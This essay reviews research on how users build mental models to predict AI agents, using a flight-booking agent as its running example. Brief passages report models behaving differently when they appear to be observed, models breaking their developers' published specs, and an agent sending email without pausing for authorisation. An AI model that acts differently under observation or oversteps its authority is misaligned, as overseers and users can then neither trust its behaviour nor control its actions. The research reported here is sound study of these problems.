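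The "if" half of the claim is almost true by definition. If a user has the concept behind an algorithm, and her way of applying it gives the same answers as the algorithm's, she will predict it correctly. Popowski and colleagues say this follows "by construction". The experiment tested whether people can discover the concept from a page of posts and ten rounds of feedback, which is less certain. If the random swaps turned the answers to 40% of the pairs into coin tosses, even the programmer who wrote the algorithm would average only 80%. Part of the low accuracy on those rankings would then come from randomness that no mental model could predict.

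The "only if" half has exceptions, because some participants predicted well for the wrong reasons. About 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a description that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. Posts with many likes also had many reposts, so someone who believed the feed was sorted by reposts would predict perfectly when it was sorted by likes. One participant scored 87% by always choosing the shorter post, although the algorithm used the ratio of likes, reposts and views. Two others, whose algorithm counted words like "I" and "my", predicted nearly perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old.

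These coincidences had already affected an earlier version of the study. People predicted a ranking by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although the researchers had classified it as not compact. The researchers traced this to correlated features, and in a follow-up they lowered people's accuracy by choosing posts without those correlations. They then replaced this ranking and two others for the final experiment. They disclose all of this and their explanation is plausible, but the "only if" now holds only where no convenient shortcut exists, and such shortcuts are common in everyday life. A wrong model, like the valve theory of the thermostat, can work well until the features it relies on stop being correlated.

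Ranking posts is also far simpler than booking a flight. The algorithms never changed, each question had two possible answers, and nobody's feed was personalised. Popowski and colleagues add that predicting errors may require a different kind of understanding, which often includes some knowledge of the system's inner workings. An agent takes many steps, each of which depends on the result of the last. If a user could predict each step 85% of the time, independently of the others, she would predict all ten steps of a run only about 20% of the time. But she seldom needs to predict every step. A traveller who can predict what the agent will buy doesn't care which page it opens first.

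### Applying the conditions to the flight agent

The traveller can expect to learn only some of her agent's habits. Price, departure time and number of stops appear on every ticket, so she can think of rules that use them. She is much less likely to think of a note the agent stored in March, an instruction from its developer to avoid a certain booking site, or an airline page that failed to load.

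A rule like "book the cheapest nonstop" is compact, but one that weighs fare, layover, baggage fees, the airline's record of delays and the user's past complaints is not, unless it happens to match an idea the user already has a name for, such as "what a careful friend would book".

The word "reasonable" in her request is available and compact, but it may not be aligned. She might think $80 a reasonable price for avoiding a night in an airport, while the agent consistently spends no more than $40. People tolerate some mismatch. In the feed experiment, participants regularly kept wrong theories that still gave the right answer about 70% of the time. But she would need several bookings to notice that the agent's limit differs from hers, and more to learn by how much.

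Users may also be able to learn some parts of an agent's behaviour but not others. A rule that the agent asks before spending more than $100 over the old fare meets all three conditions, even if its choice of flight meets none. Popowski and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that users might be able to predict a personalised system with the simple idea that "it picks what I like". This idea would suit an agent that remembers its user's preferences.

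Participants in the feed experiment also saw posts from both the top and the bottom of the ranking, and the contrast helped them spot the pattern. The traveller's confirmation email shows only the flight the agent bought, not the thirty it rejected. A $210 ticket at 9 a.m. could fit many rules, and she can't narrow them down without knowing what else was on sale.

### Using a system without coming to understand it

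Five days of use were not enough for people to learn how a music recommender behaved in an experiment by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), *Tell Me More?*. They gave 62 people AuPair, an internet radio service that built stations around an artist the listener named. Listeners could adjust a station by rating songs, asking for something more energetic, or setting guidelines such as "never play songs from the 1980s".

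Everyone received a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. About half had another 15 minutes on how the recommender worked, including how it judged artists' similarity from the words people used to describe them. All participants then answered six questions about which of four actions would best achieve a given change in the music, and said how many options they could rule out. They took the same test five days later. Scores could range from −24, for someone always confident and always wrong, to +24.

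The group with the extra explanation scored higher both times. That isn't surprising on the first day, because the explanation covered the same controls as the test. But neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, so using the radio didn't close the gap. Even though their mental models hadn't improved, people in the group without the explanation came to think they understood the system better. Their rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, about level with the other group's 5.3.

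Listeners who understood the recommender better at the end were no more satisfied with their playlists. Those whose understanding had improved most during the study were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but the improvement explained only 7% of the variation in listeners' answers. AuPair's small music library may have made the results less clear, since some people wanted songs it didn't have.

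A year later, the group asked how much a recommender should explain. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between soundness, which is whether everything in an explanation is true of the system, and completeness, which is whether the explanation covers the whole system. The researchers played each of 17 people up to eight recommended songs, with printed explanations of why the system had chosen them. The system combined 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed a sample of those trees, and the least sound replaced them all with a rule about a single feature, such as loudness. More complete explanations added a chart of the whole process and showed more of the similar listeners whose tastes the system had used.

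The researchers scored people's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting their correct and incorrect statements about the system. Three of the four best scores came from the group whose explanations were both sound and complete. The group with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores, because its members focused on the details of the decision trees and missed the overall process. People with complete but oversimplified explanations understood more than they did, but gave the three lowest trust ratings. One woman couldn't see why the system kept going back to loudness. Each group had only four or five people, so these results can only suggest a pattern.

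This result can be reconciled with the idea that a predictable system must be compact, even though the fullest explanation was also the most complicated, because the two studies measured different things. Kulesza and colleagues counted what people could say about the mechanism, which reflects a structural model, while Popowski and colleagues measured people's predictions, which need only a functional one. Someone could learn every step of a recommender's process and still be unable to predict the next song. Better understanding didn't make the 17 listeners happier with the recommendations, and if anything those with higher scores liked them slightly less.

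### Whether an accurate mental model improves results

Understanding a system is more likely to help when a person has to work with it. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020), 89 people played an online word game with an AI agent called WordBot. WordBot gave one-word hints about a secret word, and the player had up to five guesses. Afterwards, the players answered questions about how they thought WordBot worked.

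The researchers split the players at the median number of wins. The less successful half more often believed that WordBot adjusted its hints to their wrong guesses, which it rarely did, and that it remembered earlier games, which it never did. They also overestimated how often it used opposites as hints. The more successful half were unsure about these abilities or doubted them. Playing ten games instead of five made no difference to how well people understood the agent.

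A player who knows that WordBot ignores her wrong guesses will read its third hint as a new clue to the word rather than a response to her last guess, and that could well help her win. It is also possible that winning gave people a clearer view of the agent, or that good players are more observant. Gero and colleagues didn't assign players their mental models, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

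They also warn against relying on knowledge of how an agent was built. WordBot had access to a database that described Paris as the capital of France and the home of the Eiffel Tower, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports a more controlled test concerning the error boundary. Participants judged whether objects of different shapes, colours and sizes on an assembly line were defective, and an AI system called Marvin recommended an answer. Accepting the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Participants could instead press a button that computed the right answer, but doing so earned nothing. Accepting therefore makes money on average only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

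The researchers had decided at random which objects were defective, so participants couldn't judge for themselves and could make money only by learning when Marvin failed. In one worker's record, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. She then made several mistakes on small blue circles before she learned to override Marvin on those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, she apparently realised that colour didn't matter, and from then on she made the best choice every time.

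Bansal and colleagues varied three things:

- *Simplicity.* People earned more when Marvin failed on a single kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two unrelated kinds, such as red squares and small circles.
- *Number of features.* They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more places to look for a pattern.
- *Consistency.* They learned best when Marvin always failed on one kind of object and never on others. When it failed on 85% of that kind and also on 15% of everything else, their choices hardly improved and stayed at around 50% correct.

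The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Accepting a correct answer from Marvin earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, so when Marvin was right 85% of the time, accepting its answer earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. Participants had little reason to work out when accepting was worthwhile. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam, which may have removed some people who tried to learn the boundary and failed.

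Even so, the experiment shows that one of two equally accurate systems can be more useful to people because its errors are easier to learn. An accurate mental model improves results here because participants must make a decision that depends on it. The game removes everything else that might help them, so it can't show how much such a model would help a doctor who also knows the patient, or a traveller who can read a timetable. There is still little evidence. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper from July, little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

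The flight agent has trouble with departures just after midnight, which is a simple boundary for the traveller to learn. If it instead misread one date in fifty at random, it might make fewer mistakes overall, but the traveller would have to check every booking or accept the risk.

### When an update makes the mental model obsolete

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure how much of a user's experience with a system still applies after an update. Their compatibility score is the fraction of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

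In a hypothetical run of 100 objects on Marvin's assembly line, the old Marvin is right about 80, and an experienced worker knows which. She earns 4 cents for each correct answer she accepts, loses 16 for each wrong one, and earns nothing for objects she works out herself. She accepts Marvin's answer on those 80 and works out the other 20, so she earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. The new Marvin is right about 90, but 8 of its 10 errors fall among the 80 she trusts, which gives it a compatibility score of 72/80, or 90%. If she carries on as before, her earnings halve to 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents, even though Marvin is more accurate. If she knew the new error boundary, she would earn 90 × 4 = 360 cents.

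Bansal and colleagues confirmed in experiments that updating a system to be more accurate can make the person and the system do worse together. They also found that ordinary training methods didn't produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. To address this, they penalised new errors when retraining the model.

Penalising new errors makes updates more compatible, but more compatible updates tend to bring smaller gains in performance, according to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025). That paper uses the term "update opacity" for users' difficulty in understanding what an update has changed. Researchers have also extended compatibility from a system's answers to its explanations for them, according to *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026). The 2019 experiments remain a standard reference. *Hyperspherical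 Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (October 2026) still cites Bansal and colleagues for the point that users find it hard, and sometimes unsafe, to adjust their mental models after an update.

Some later research has looked at trust instead. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises findings that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that just telling them about an update can help restore their trust after failures. Neither finding shows that people can predict how the new version will behave. A traveller who reads "your agent has been improved" has a reason to be careful, but she still doesn't know which of her expectations to drop.

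The compatibility score is harder to apply to agents than to Marvin because it requires a right answer for each case, and a flight booking may not have one. A developer could instead run the old and new versions of an agent on the same thousand past requests and count how often they buy the same ticket, ask the same question or stop at the same price. This would measure how much the behaviour had changed, whether for better or worse. A list of the cases where the versions differed would show users where their old predictions were likely to fail.

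## Understanding an agent as one understands a friend or teammate

Instead of using an agent, the traveller might ask a friend to rebook her flight. She would expect him to skip the 5 a.m. departure, because he knows what she is like in the mornings, and to ring her before spending an extra $200, because he is careful with other people's money. She has never seen a list of his rules, let alone a scan of his brain. Perhaps she could get to know an agent in the same way. The argument for this has four steps:

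1. People predict their friends well without seeing inside their heads.
2. They do it by attributing beliefs, desires and a character to a friend, and by correcting these when he surprises them.
3. AI agents act in ways that such attributions fit.
4. Users can therefore understand agents as they understand friends.

If the argument works, it removes an obstacle found in the feed experiment. Participants could predict an algorithm only if it matched a concept they already had, and nearly everyone has a concept of what a careful friend would do.

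Friends are harder to predict than the argument assumes. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide. The people who would decide for them, mostly close relatives, tried to guess their answers and got 68% right. These choices were unfamiliar, and the traveller would probably do better at guessing which flight her friend will book because she has seen him travel, but seeing an agent's past bookings would probably help her predict its choices too.

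### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the method in the second step the intentional stance. Someone who takes it treats a system as rational and works out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to observe, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. She then predicts that it will do whatever would serve those wants if the beliefs were true. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) says that a person takes the intentional stance when she attributes beliefs and desires to a machine and also assumes that it will act rationally on them. Without that assumption, saying that a robot vacuum cleaner "wants to go to the kitchen" may be only a manner of speaking.

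The method is most useful where other ways of predicting behaviour fail. *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) contrasts two standard examples, a thermostat and a chess computer. One can say that a thermostat turns on the heating because it wants the room at 73 degrees Fahrenheit and knows that it is colder, but a description of the switch predicts the same thing. Dennett held in 1971 that attributing beliefs and goals to a chess computer is in practice the only way to predict its moves. The club player from the earlier example still can't foresee the engine's best moves, but she can be fairly sure that it will take a queen she leaves undefended.

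A flight agent suits this method in one respect, because much of what it "believes" is text it has received. Suppose the traveller phones her hotel and moves her arrival from Thursday to Friday. The agent can read her email but can't hear her calls, so she can predict that it will still look for a Thursday flight. Psychologists call this kind of test a false-belief task. Thellman and Ziemke recommend it for research on robots because it distinguishes predictions based on what the robot believes from predictions based on the facts alone. If the agent's information had been correct, the traveller could have predicted its behaviour without thinking about what it knew.

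None of this settles whether the agent really has beliefs. Thellman and Ziemke point out that people follow a cartoon by attributing anger to Donald Duck, without having to think that a drawing has a mind. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, have treated the capacity for real beliefs as a biological property. Others stay closer to Dennett. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) argues that the answer depends on whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. The traveller doesn't have to resolve this dispute, because she only needs her predictions to come true.

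She does need to know how far she can rely on these attributions. "It cares about my sleep" may fit every booking so far and still fail to predict what the agent does on an unusual trip, because it doesn't explain why the agent behaves that way. There was also little evidence on whether the stance helps at all. Thellman and Ziemke found in 2019 that researchers had often shown that people take the intentional stance toward robots, but had hardly ever measured whether it helped them predict what the robots would do.

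### Explaining actions by reasons

People use the same attributions to explain an action afterwards. Malle, Knobe and Nelson's *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007) gives the example of Anne, who wants to do well in a test and therefore both studies all night and feels nervous about the results. Her desire is a reason for the studying but only a cause of the nervousness, because she chose only the studying. When people give a reason for an action, they assume that the person was aware of the reason and that the action made sense in light of it. In this case, they assume that Anne wanted to do well, believed that studying would help, and so decided to study.

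Malle and colleagues also describe explanations that give the background to a decision rather than the person's reason for it. "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy" is one example, since Kim did not reason that, being lazy, she should stay at home. Explanations that cite upbringing, culture or habit work in the same way. The traveller can often supply both the reason and the background for an old friend's decision. An agent's background consists of its training and its developer's instructions, and she usually knows little about either. Sometimes the agent may have had no reason. If two flights were almost equally good and a random draw between two words decided the choice, the booking had a cause, but it would be false to say that the agent "thought I would like the window seat".

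In *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* (2017), Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle proposed that people would expect machines, like humans, to give reasons for their actions, and that designers should therefore build machines that can. In a later experiment, they found that people used the same kinds of explanation for robots' behaviour as for humans', though in somewhat different proportions. Gyevnar and colleagues report a similar tendency with self-driving cars in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025).

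For one type of agent, explanations of this kind are accurate because programmers write the goals, the conditions for pursuing them and the preferences among them directly into the software. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that fetches coffee. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) It can go to the kitchen with a staff card, to a colleague called Ann who has a coffee machine in her office, or to a shop. Suppose it picks up its own card and heads for the kitchen. Asked why it took the card, it gives six facts:

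- It wants kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann is out.
- It would rather use its own card than borrow one.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Two of these, that it has a card and that it prefers to use it, are enough to explain why it took its own card *instead of* a colleague's.

Winikoff tested both kinds of answer on 104 people, with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone as the agents. People who read the short answers trusted the systems more than those who read the full ones. The full answers produced no more trust than no explanation, and in two of the six scenarios they left people less confident that the system had done the right thing. So an explanation can be accurate, and come in the form people use for each other, without making a system seem more trustworthy. Winikoff asked participants how well they understood the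 systems but didn't ask them to predict anything, so it is still open whether such an explanation makes a system more predictable.

A language-model agent has no such list of goals to consult. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a method that works from observed behaviour instead. The researcher first guesses at a desire, such as "claim the refund", and then counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation and what follows. For a single step,

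$$P(\text{action and next situation} \mid \text{situation}) = P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{next situation} \mid \text{situation, action})$$

Multiplying these probabilities along each route that ends with the desired action, then adding the results, gives the strength of the agent's "intention". Suppose the flight agent opens the airline's refund form in 80% of cancellations, the form loads half the time, and the agent submits it whenever it loads. Its intention to claim the refund is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Much of the shortfall from 1 comes from the airline's website, so Montese compares the figure with the highest one the agent could have reached by always choosing the right action, which here is 0.5.

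The method has used data on real driving to produce explanations of what self-driving cars do, such as "it stopped because it intended to avoid a collision". Montese doubts that the method will be as reliable for agents built on language models. The reason given is that these models learn to predict the next token rather than the meaning of language. That reason is weaker now that developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks. But a researcher who counts an agent's actions under one set of instructions still can't assume that the agent will take them as often under another.

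### What teammates need from each other

Friendship may be too demanding a comparison. A surgeon and a nurse who met that morning can work together smoothly, and the nurse often has the next instrument ready before the surgeon asks. In the early 1990s, Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse used the idea of *shared mental models* to explain such cases. On their account, members of a good team understand the task, the equipment and each other's jobs in compatible ways, so each can anticipate what the others will need.

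*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets out what teamwork requires. People make a "Basic Compact", usually without saying so, to work toward shared goals and to signal if they are dropping out. They can predict one another's actions and redirect them when conditions change. They also work to maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. During an army exercise, for example, a critical event appeared on a display that the whole staff could see, but the brigade commander still telephoned one of his officers because he couldn't tell if the man had noticed it.

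Machines did badly by this standard in 2004. Klein and colleagues warned that using one's own thinking as a guide often works with human teammates but usually fails with machines, and they cited airline pilots who were baffled by what their flight-management computers were doing, why, and what the computers would do next. At best, Klein and colleagues expected agents to join a team as a young child or a novice might, taking language literally and missing nuance. Agents built on language models now do better than that, and rarely need to be told, for example, that "as cheaply as is reasonable" rules out a three-day bus journey.

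They also warned that the more a system adapts to its user, the harder it may be for the user to adapt to the system, because its behaviour keeps changing. This still applies to an agent that learns from the traveller's complaints, which may book flights she likes better yet surprise her more often. If it adapts until it reliably picks what she likes, "it picks what I like" becomes a simple and accurate model. Until then, each correction she makes changes the behaviour she is trying to predict.

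### A capable teammate that people disliked

The card game Hanabi provided an early test of whether a capable AI makes a good teammate. Players cooperate to build five piles of cards in the right order. Each can see her partner's cards but not her own, and they can communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as which of the partner's cards are red. A good player therefore asks why her partner gave that particular hint at that moment. In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two AI agents, without telling them which was which (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*). SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer. Other-Play had learned the game by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results, and its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

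The teams' scores did not differ significantly. But when people compared the agents directly, they preferred SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which agent they trusted more and which they understood better. They were split on which took more mental effort. One participant scored 57 points over three games with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, and still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. Experienced players rated Other-Play especially low. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

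People were looking for a reason behind each move, as Malle's account would predict, but Other-Play's training assumed a partner trained in the same way, not one who would look for reasons. Some agents of this type use a hint about colour to mean "discard your fifth card". Someone who receives that hint will wonder why the colour matters. She would have to learn the code by watching many games, because she can't work it out by thinking about her partner's beliefs and desires.

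The study measured whether people felt they understood the agents, not whether they could predict the agents' moves. Its main result also looks less clear after a larger follow-up. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play with two agents from a pool of eight. This time, people rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly for teamwork. Some of the highest-rated agents had also learned by reinforcement, but their training started from the literal meaning of the hints, without private codes. Learning by reinforcement was therefore not in itself what made Other-Play hard to work with.

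The team's score explained only about 4% of the variation in how people rated the agent, once the researchers excluded an agent that played at random. Moves that looked senseless seem to have mattered more. Participants could press a button to flag questionable moves, and 43% of the flags raised after an agent played a card were for cards already known to be unplayable.

Language models learn from human writing, so they start with human conventions and are less likely than Other-Play to mean "discard" when they say "red". This makes them better candidates than any agent in the Hanabi studies for being understood as one understands a friend or teammate. However, their fluency can also hide differences between how they decide and how a person would. Other-Play's partners soon noticed that something was wrong, but users get no such warning from an agent that writes like a considerate colleague.

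### What friendship rests on

The traveller can predict her friend by imagining herself in his place because, like her, he gets tired, hates airports at four in the morning and knows what it would be like to miss a wedding. An agent has none of these experiences. It has learned from a vast amount of text by people who have had them, and it often chooses as they would, but people tend to overestimate the similarity.

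A user has known her friend for years, and he remembers those years too. An agent's memory of her consists of the notes its software has kept, and she may not know which ones it will use. But she could give the agent the same request twenty times and compare the results, which no friendship would allow. Thousands of users could also pool what they have learned, since they are all dealing with the same agent apart from its settings and notes.

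Her friend has moods, but she can usually see when he is tired or in a hurry. When an agent's choice varies because of a random draw, nothing in its tone shows it. Zhang and colleagues review tests of older language models in which adding an emoji to a request significantly changed the output. Some models, unlike people, also gave different judgements of similarity when the order of the items changed. Newer models may be steadier, but a user can't assume that an agent will treat a rephrased request as the same request. A new model version can also weigh money against sleep differently while keeping the same name, roughly as if someone else had replaced her friend overnight.

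Finally, her friend has something to lose. If he promises to check the fares again tomorrow and forgets, he will have to face her. An agent can make the same promise even when nothing in its software will restart it the next day. It suffers no embarrassment, and any penalty falls on a company. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Such liability gives companies a reason to make agents reliable, but it doesn't help a user predict what a particular agent will do.

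### Trained character and published rules

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that developers train models toward a stable character and publish documents that describe it. A user who has read such a document has grounds for her expectations of the agent from the first day, which she lacks with most new acquaintances.

The two best-known documents on how AI models should behave take different approaches. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, rewritten in January 2026, describes values and explains the thinking behind them. It includes a short list of absolute prohibitions but otherwise prefers good judgement to fixed rules, while acknowledging that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times, contains more rules. It ranks instructions from OpenAI, the developer who builds a product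 and the user, so that a reader can work out which should take priority in a conflict. For agents, it calls for an agreed scope of action, including acceptable side effects, costs and when to check back with the user.

Klein and colleagues give a reason to take such documents seriously. Members of experienced teams learn to predict each other through long practice, but organisations with high staff turnover can't rely on that, so they use explicit procedures. An agent whose underlying model changes every few months resembles an organisation with high turnover. After an update, what users learned about the old version may be of little use, but a written rule can still apply.

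Users can predict an agent's behaviour from its developer's published guidelines only if the model follows them. *SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines, using the developers' own models as judges. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of requests in which worthwhile principles conflict. Twelve leading models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models were much more likely to break the company's Model Spec on requests where their answers diverged, and the AI judges often gave conflicting verdicts on whether an answer complied with it. If capable models interpret a document's requirements differently, users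 will not be able to predict an agent's conduct from it.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025), by Pengrui Han and colleagues, found that training makes models describe their own personalities more consistently, but that these descriptions do not reliably predict what the models do. People's descriptions of themselves are also imperfect guides, but the traveller would normally judge her friend by how he has behaved. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues, found that three openly available models could drift from their usual helpful character during a conversation. Emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own nature were common triggers.

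Developers have since released newer models, which may follow their documents more closely. Most of this research concerned conversations rather than long tasks with tools. Researchers who search for conflicts between principles will also find more problems than an ordinary user encounters. Tests can also understate problems, because some models behave differently when they appear to be under observation.

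The documents are most useful to the traveller on broad points. She can reasonably expect her agent not to invent a booking reference, and to check with her before doing something costly that she hasn't authorised. They are much less useful for the return ticket whose second half the agent plans to throw away, which would save her money but break the airline's rules. No published document states whether the agent will pay $40 or $80 to spare her a night in an airport. The company that built the rebooking service may have set a limit, but she can't read its instructions. She has to find out as she would with a new colleague, by asking the agent or watching what it does.

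## Mistakes people make by expecting AI to behave like a person

Before users have asked an agent anything or watched it work, they already have some idea of what it will do. With little else to go on, they may assume it will choose roughly as most people would, or as they would themselves. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) measures how wrong these guesses can be. The paper uses the term *anthropomorphic projection* for expecting an AI's choices to be closer to typical human choices than they are, and *self-projection* for expecting an AI to choose as one would oneself.

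### Guessing what a chatbot will choose

In January 2025, He and colleagues recruited 300 people online in the United States. Participants first made nine decisions for small amounts of real money. They divided tokens between themselves and a stranger, placed bets, named the payment that would persuade them to wait another month, and played two games against other participants. They then predicted what an AI chatbot chose, on average, when making the same decisions on behalf of a busy user. They could read the exact instructions the chatbot received, and they earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The researchers did not tell participants that the chatbot was GPT-4o.

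These are the averages for six of the nine problems:

| Problem | People chose | People predicted the AI would choose | GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
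| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. He and colleagues express this as a score, r, which is 0 if the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 if it equals the AI's. In the first problem, the prediction was 4.4 tokens from the human average and 17.3 from GPT-4o's, so r is 4.4 / (4.4 + 17.3), or 0.20. The nine scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

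The score does not reflect the direction of people's guesses, so one result looks better than it was. In the betting problem, people expected the AI to bet slightly more than they themselves did, but it bet far less. The score of 0.15 makes it look as if they allowed for a small part of the difference, but they got its direction wrong.

Participants' predictions also varied with their own choices. A participant who gave away 10 tokens more than another expected the AI to give about 3.5 more. Across the nine problems, the slope relating predictions to participants' own choices ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. To check whether participants were just repeating answers they remembered giving, the researchers also asked them to predict how the AI would divide 200 tokens, a problem they hadn't faced themselves. Generous participants again expected a generous AI. Participants' choices in the other giving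 problems explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their bets explained at most 4%. People therefore seem to attribute their own generosity to the AI.

Participants who used AI at least two days a week, or paid for it, were no more accurate than the rest, and the researchers found no reliable sign that they projected less. Nobody learned the right answers during the experiment, so although ordinary use had not corrected people's guesses, practice with feedback still might.

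The size of the error also depends on the model. He and colleagues gave the same problems to three other models, and the average gift ranged from 0 out of 100 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 89 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 5 of the 27 comparisons with these models, people's predictions were closer to the AI's choice than to the human choice. GPT-4o also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, whereas an agent usually reasons first and might choose differently.

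### A formula for the guess

He and colleagues combine the two kinds of projection in one formula:

$$\text{predicted choice} = \rho \times \text{own choice} + (1-\rho) \times \text{human average} + r \times (\text{AI's choice} - \text{human average})$$

Rho (ρ) measures self-projection, and a low r means strong anthropomorphic projection. Someone with accurate beliefs would have a ρ of 0 and an r of 1.

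Suppose the traveller would pay $60 extra for a direct flight, the average person would pay $50, and the agent will pay $80. If ρ is 0.3 and r is 0.2, her prediction is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 18 + 35 + 6, or $59. She expects the agent to pay $1 less than she would, but it will pay $20 more. Someone who would pay only $20 extra would predict 6 + 35 + 6, or $47, although the agent would still pay $80 on their behalf.

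When people predicted the AI's choice, the weights on their own choice and the AI's real one (ρ and r) added up to between 0.28 and 0.60. The weights would have added up to 1 if people had only averaged the two. People predicted as if they gave most of the remaining weight to what a typical person would do.

Under the formula, the agent makes the same choice for every user. If the agent has notes on the traveller's preferences, part of her taste does affect what it buys. She is then projecting only when she expects it to share preferences that the notes leave out.

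### Why users delegate too much

In the example, the traveller has little reason to make the decision herself, because she thinks the agent will spend what she would have spent. He and colleagues work out the consequences in a theoretical model. A user faces a decision whose details she doesn't yet know. She can make her usual choice without looking, study the details, which takes effort, and then choose correctly, or hand the decision to the agent. A choice loses points equal to the square of its distance from the best one, so if the usual choice typically misses by 10, it loses about 100 points.

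If the agent instead always misses by 60, the loss is 3,600 points. A user with an r of 0.2 expects it to miss by only a fifth of that, or 12, for a loss of 144. That is still worse than 100, so she never delegates, and her misperception does no harm.

The developer then improves the agent so that it misses by only 40. Delegating now loses her 1,600 points, but she expects the agent to miss by 8 and lose her 64. She therefore delegates whenever studying the details would lose her more than 64 points, and loses 1,600 each time. With the worse agent, she never lost more than about 100. The improvement leaves her worse off because she now delegates decisions that the agent still handles badly. A user with accurate beliefs would have delegated to neither version. If the agent missed by only 5, delegating would lose her 25 points and her misperception would matter much less.

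Self-projection can have the same effect even if the agent chooses exactly as the average person would. Suppose a user's taste is 12 points from the average. She loses 12², or 144, by delegating, which is more than she would lose with her usual choice. But with a ρ of 0.3 she expects to lose only (0.7 × 12)², or about 71, so she sometimes delegates. With the same ρ, a user whose taste is 16 points from the average expects to lose about 125, so she keeps the decision and ends up better off than the first user.

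Participants in that experiment made predictions but never had to delegate. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between two AI agents, one working from their written instructions and the other from choices they had made. Of these participants, 82% picked the agent they expected to match their preferences at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Those who picked the agent with written instructions believed on average that it would do better, but it did worse. For about three-quarters of participants, past choices conveyed their preferences at least as well as their words did. The traveller's agent may therefore learn less from the phrase "as cheaply as is reasonable" than from a list of her last ten bookings.

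Users may also expect an agent to ask permission when a person would. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students gave a general-purpose agent tasks that included writing email and making plans. They generally rated the results as successful but were often uneasy that the agent had acted without authorisation, especially with email. One participant admitted to having started the sending but had still expected the agent to pause before an irreversible step. A human assistant might well have checked first. The study doesn't establish that the students had human assistants in mind, but it shows that people can be satisfied with an agent's work even if they failed to predict what it would do.

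### People also mispredict one another

These mistakes may have little to do with AI if people are just as bad at predicting each other. He and colleagues repeated their experiment in September 2025 with 300 new participants, who predicted other participants' choices instead of a chatbot's. Self-projection was about as strong as in the original experiment. The slope for AI averaged 0.87 times the slope for people and was lower in six of the nine problems.

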